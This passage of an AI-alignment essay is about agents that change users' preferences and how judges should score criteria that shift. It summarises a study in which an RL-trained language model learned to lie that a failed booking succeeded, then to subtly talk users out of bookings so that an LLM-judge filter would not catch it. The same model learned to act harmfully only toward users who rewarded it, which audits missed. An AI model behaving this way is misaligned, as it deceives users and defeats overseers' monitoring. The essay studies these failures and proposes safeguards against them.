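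The same goes for a record of requirements. If the user wanted a pricing section at turn 2 but not at turn 4, the entry looks the same whether a colleague offered to present the prices or the agent persuaded the user that nobody reads pricing sections. The kinds of revision defined earlier ignore the reason for a change. A checklist can be updated without knowing the reason, but deciding which preference should count depends on it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which studies shifting moral preferences, likewise concludes that deciding which changes an AI should follow requires understanding what caused them.

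If a user drops a requirement after learning a fact, the judge can simply apply the user's better-informed preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts this approach for changes in belief but finds that it doesn't settle what to do when a well-informed person's values change.

Philosophers have argued about such cases for decades. In Parfit's best-known example, a young Russian socialist expects to inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that he will lose his ideals, so he signs a document giving the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he begs her. In the Prindle Institute's (2022) retelling, he later does change his mind, and she has to choose between his earlier request and his current one.

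She is in much the same position as a judge holding Alice's first instruction. What she should do may depend on whether the older man is still the person she promised. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, suggests that different views of personal identity support different moral claims. If he has become someone else, he can't release her from the promise. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) replies that it might be far harder to live by this view than Parfit allows. The law generally favors the later self. *The citizen choice architect* (2020) notes that in many countries people can't make binding agreements with their future selves, for example to ban themselves from casinos.

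A related debate concerns nudges, which are attempts by governments and others to steer people's choices without forbidding anything. The original test of a good nudge was whether it leaves people better off as judged by themselves. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, addresses the objection that a nudge can pass this test by changing the values people use to judge it. According to Carroll and colleagues, he proposes instead that people should approve of the nudge both before and after it. This is less strict than ParetoUD, because people are supposed to give some weight, each time they judge, to what they value at other times.

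Weighting still requires a decision. Suppose a system averages the two Bobs' ratings over three steps. With equal weights, leaving him alone scores (30 − 300)/2 = −135 and showing him conspiracy theories scores (−300 + 300)/2 = 0, so converting him scores higher. Leaving him alone scores higher only if natural Bob gets more than about 65% of the weight, and someone has to justify giving him that much.

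### Agents that learn to change the user's mind

An agent doesn't need to plan any of this. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one set of conversations, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when told about the error, so the agent learned to hide it, mostly by lying that the booking had gone through.

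The researchers then added an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, which removed conversations with harmful behaviour from the training data. The agent no longer learned to lie about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of them with remarks such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" Users who no longer wanted a ticket had no reason to object when they didn't get one.

This is the clearest case so far of an agent improving its score by changing the objective, and filtering with the judge made this behavior subtler. Williams and colleagues tried four versions of the filter, including one that scored harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples, but none was clearly the best. The filters caught most of the blatant cases, such as encouraging drug use in therapy conversations, but often missed gentle steering.

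Agents can also learn to behave harmfully only with the users who reward it. When only 2% of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the agent learned to identify them from their background information and behaved properly with everyone else. An audit of average behaviour would probably miss this. The agent scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

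The experiment was limited to a small model that is now old, simulated users, and conversations of one or two turns. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and didn't produce noticeably more harm. According to the theory, longer horizons give agents more reason to influence people, but this experiment couldn't test that.

A newer study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), did involve real people. It used an LLM judge to look for manipulative cues in conversations about public policy. The judge found them in 30.3% of responses when the researchers explicitly steered the model towards manipulation, and in 8.8% when the steering wasn't explicit. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the most common. A remark about bad weather in New York might not count as either, so a low count of cues is weak evidence that an agent has not influenced the user's goals.

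### Who may change the criteria

Suppose a user asks for a comparison with five rivals, which the agent completes successfully 60% of the time. If the agent suggests that three would be enough, the user agrees nine times out of ten, and the agent then always succeeds. A judge that adopts whatever the user currently wants will pass the agent with probability

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.96$$

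instead of 0.60. Training would therefore favour the suggestion, and by the same amount whether three rivals really are enough or the other two just take longer to research.

Restricting who can edit the rubric doesn't stop the agent from influencing it. The tools in Codex don't let the agent rewrite a stored goal, but an agent that can talk to the user can get the user to do it. Refusing to update the criteria after any suggestion from the agent would be worse, because some suggestions are good. For example, if two companies in a comparison of rivals publish no figures, a good agent should say so and propose leaving them out. Users also work out what they want by reading drafts, so even an agent that never makes a suggestion influences their criteria.

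When the agent prompts the user to change a criterion, a developer could score the work differently for delivery and for training. The judge would apply the new criterion when choosing what to deliver. For the agent's training reward, it would give the changed criterion a fixed credit of 0.6, the rate at which the agent usually meets the original criterion, regardless of what happens next. The agent would then not raise its reward by talking the user into an easier comparison, or lower it by reporting a real obstacle. Using the lower of the old and new scores would also remove the gain from an easier comparison, but it would train the agent never to propose a smaller task.

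This rule is untested, and it needs a record of who first raised each change. The record is easy to keep when the agent says "three would be enough", and much harder when it merely expresses doubts until the user gives up. The order of events may help, since a judge that can read the tool log would see that the agent began raising concerns about the weather just after the booking failed.

Asking the user to confirm is another safeguard, but the question can influence the answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), rewording the question people answered when comparing two paths had a fairly small effect on their stated preferences. A fixed question from the program, such as "Do you want three rivals or five?", is safer than one the agent writes, since training could shape the agent's wording too.

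Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how far a system may move a person's preferences at all. Let $\pi$ be the system's policy, $\pi_0$ a baseline policy for comparison, and $d$ a distance between the preferences the person would be expected to have under each. The system has to satisfy

$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le \delta_{\max} \quad \text{for all } t, \qquad \sum_t \Delta_t \le B$$

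The first condition limits how far the person's preferences may be from the baseline at any moment, and the second limits the total over time. For the report, the baseline could be an agent that delivers drafts and answers questions but never suggests a change. Two other conditions are that the person endorses the outcome from the standpoint of their final preferences, and that the system doesn't make the factual beliefs behind those preferences less accurate. Bob the conspiracy theorist would meet the endorsement condition, so that condition isn't enough by itself. An agent that lied about the weather would violate the accuracy condition, but one that selected true and discouraging facts might not.

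Kanwal and Tran do not specify the distance, the limits or the baseline, and they report no experiments. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction, because a limit based on it may prevent the change the person needs.

Alice's case needs a different approach because her first request is itself about who may change the criteria. The basic model of Carroll and colleagues can express such a wish only indirectly, because its reward functions rate actions, not changes in preferences. A judge could store the wish as a rule on amendments, separate from the criteria about food. Ideally, the assistant would ask Alice when she first makes the request what should count as a real change of mind. She might say that she has to repeat the new instruction the next day, or that one reminder is enough. The judge could then check whether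 the assistant followed her procedure before ordering the food. If nobody asked her, the developer has to decide whether the assistant obeys her earlier or later request, and should tell users in advance.
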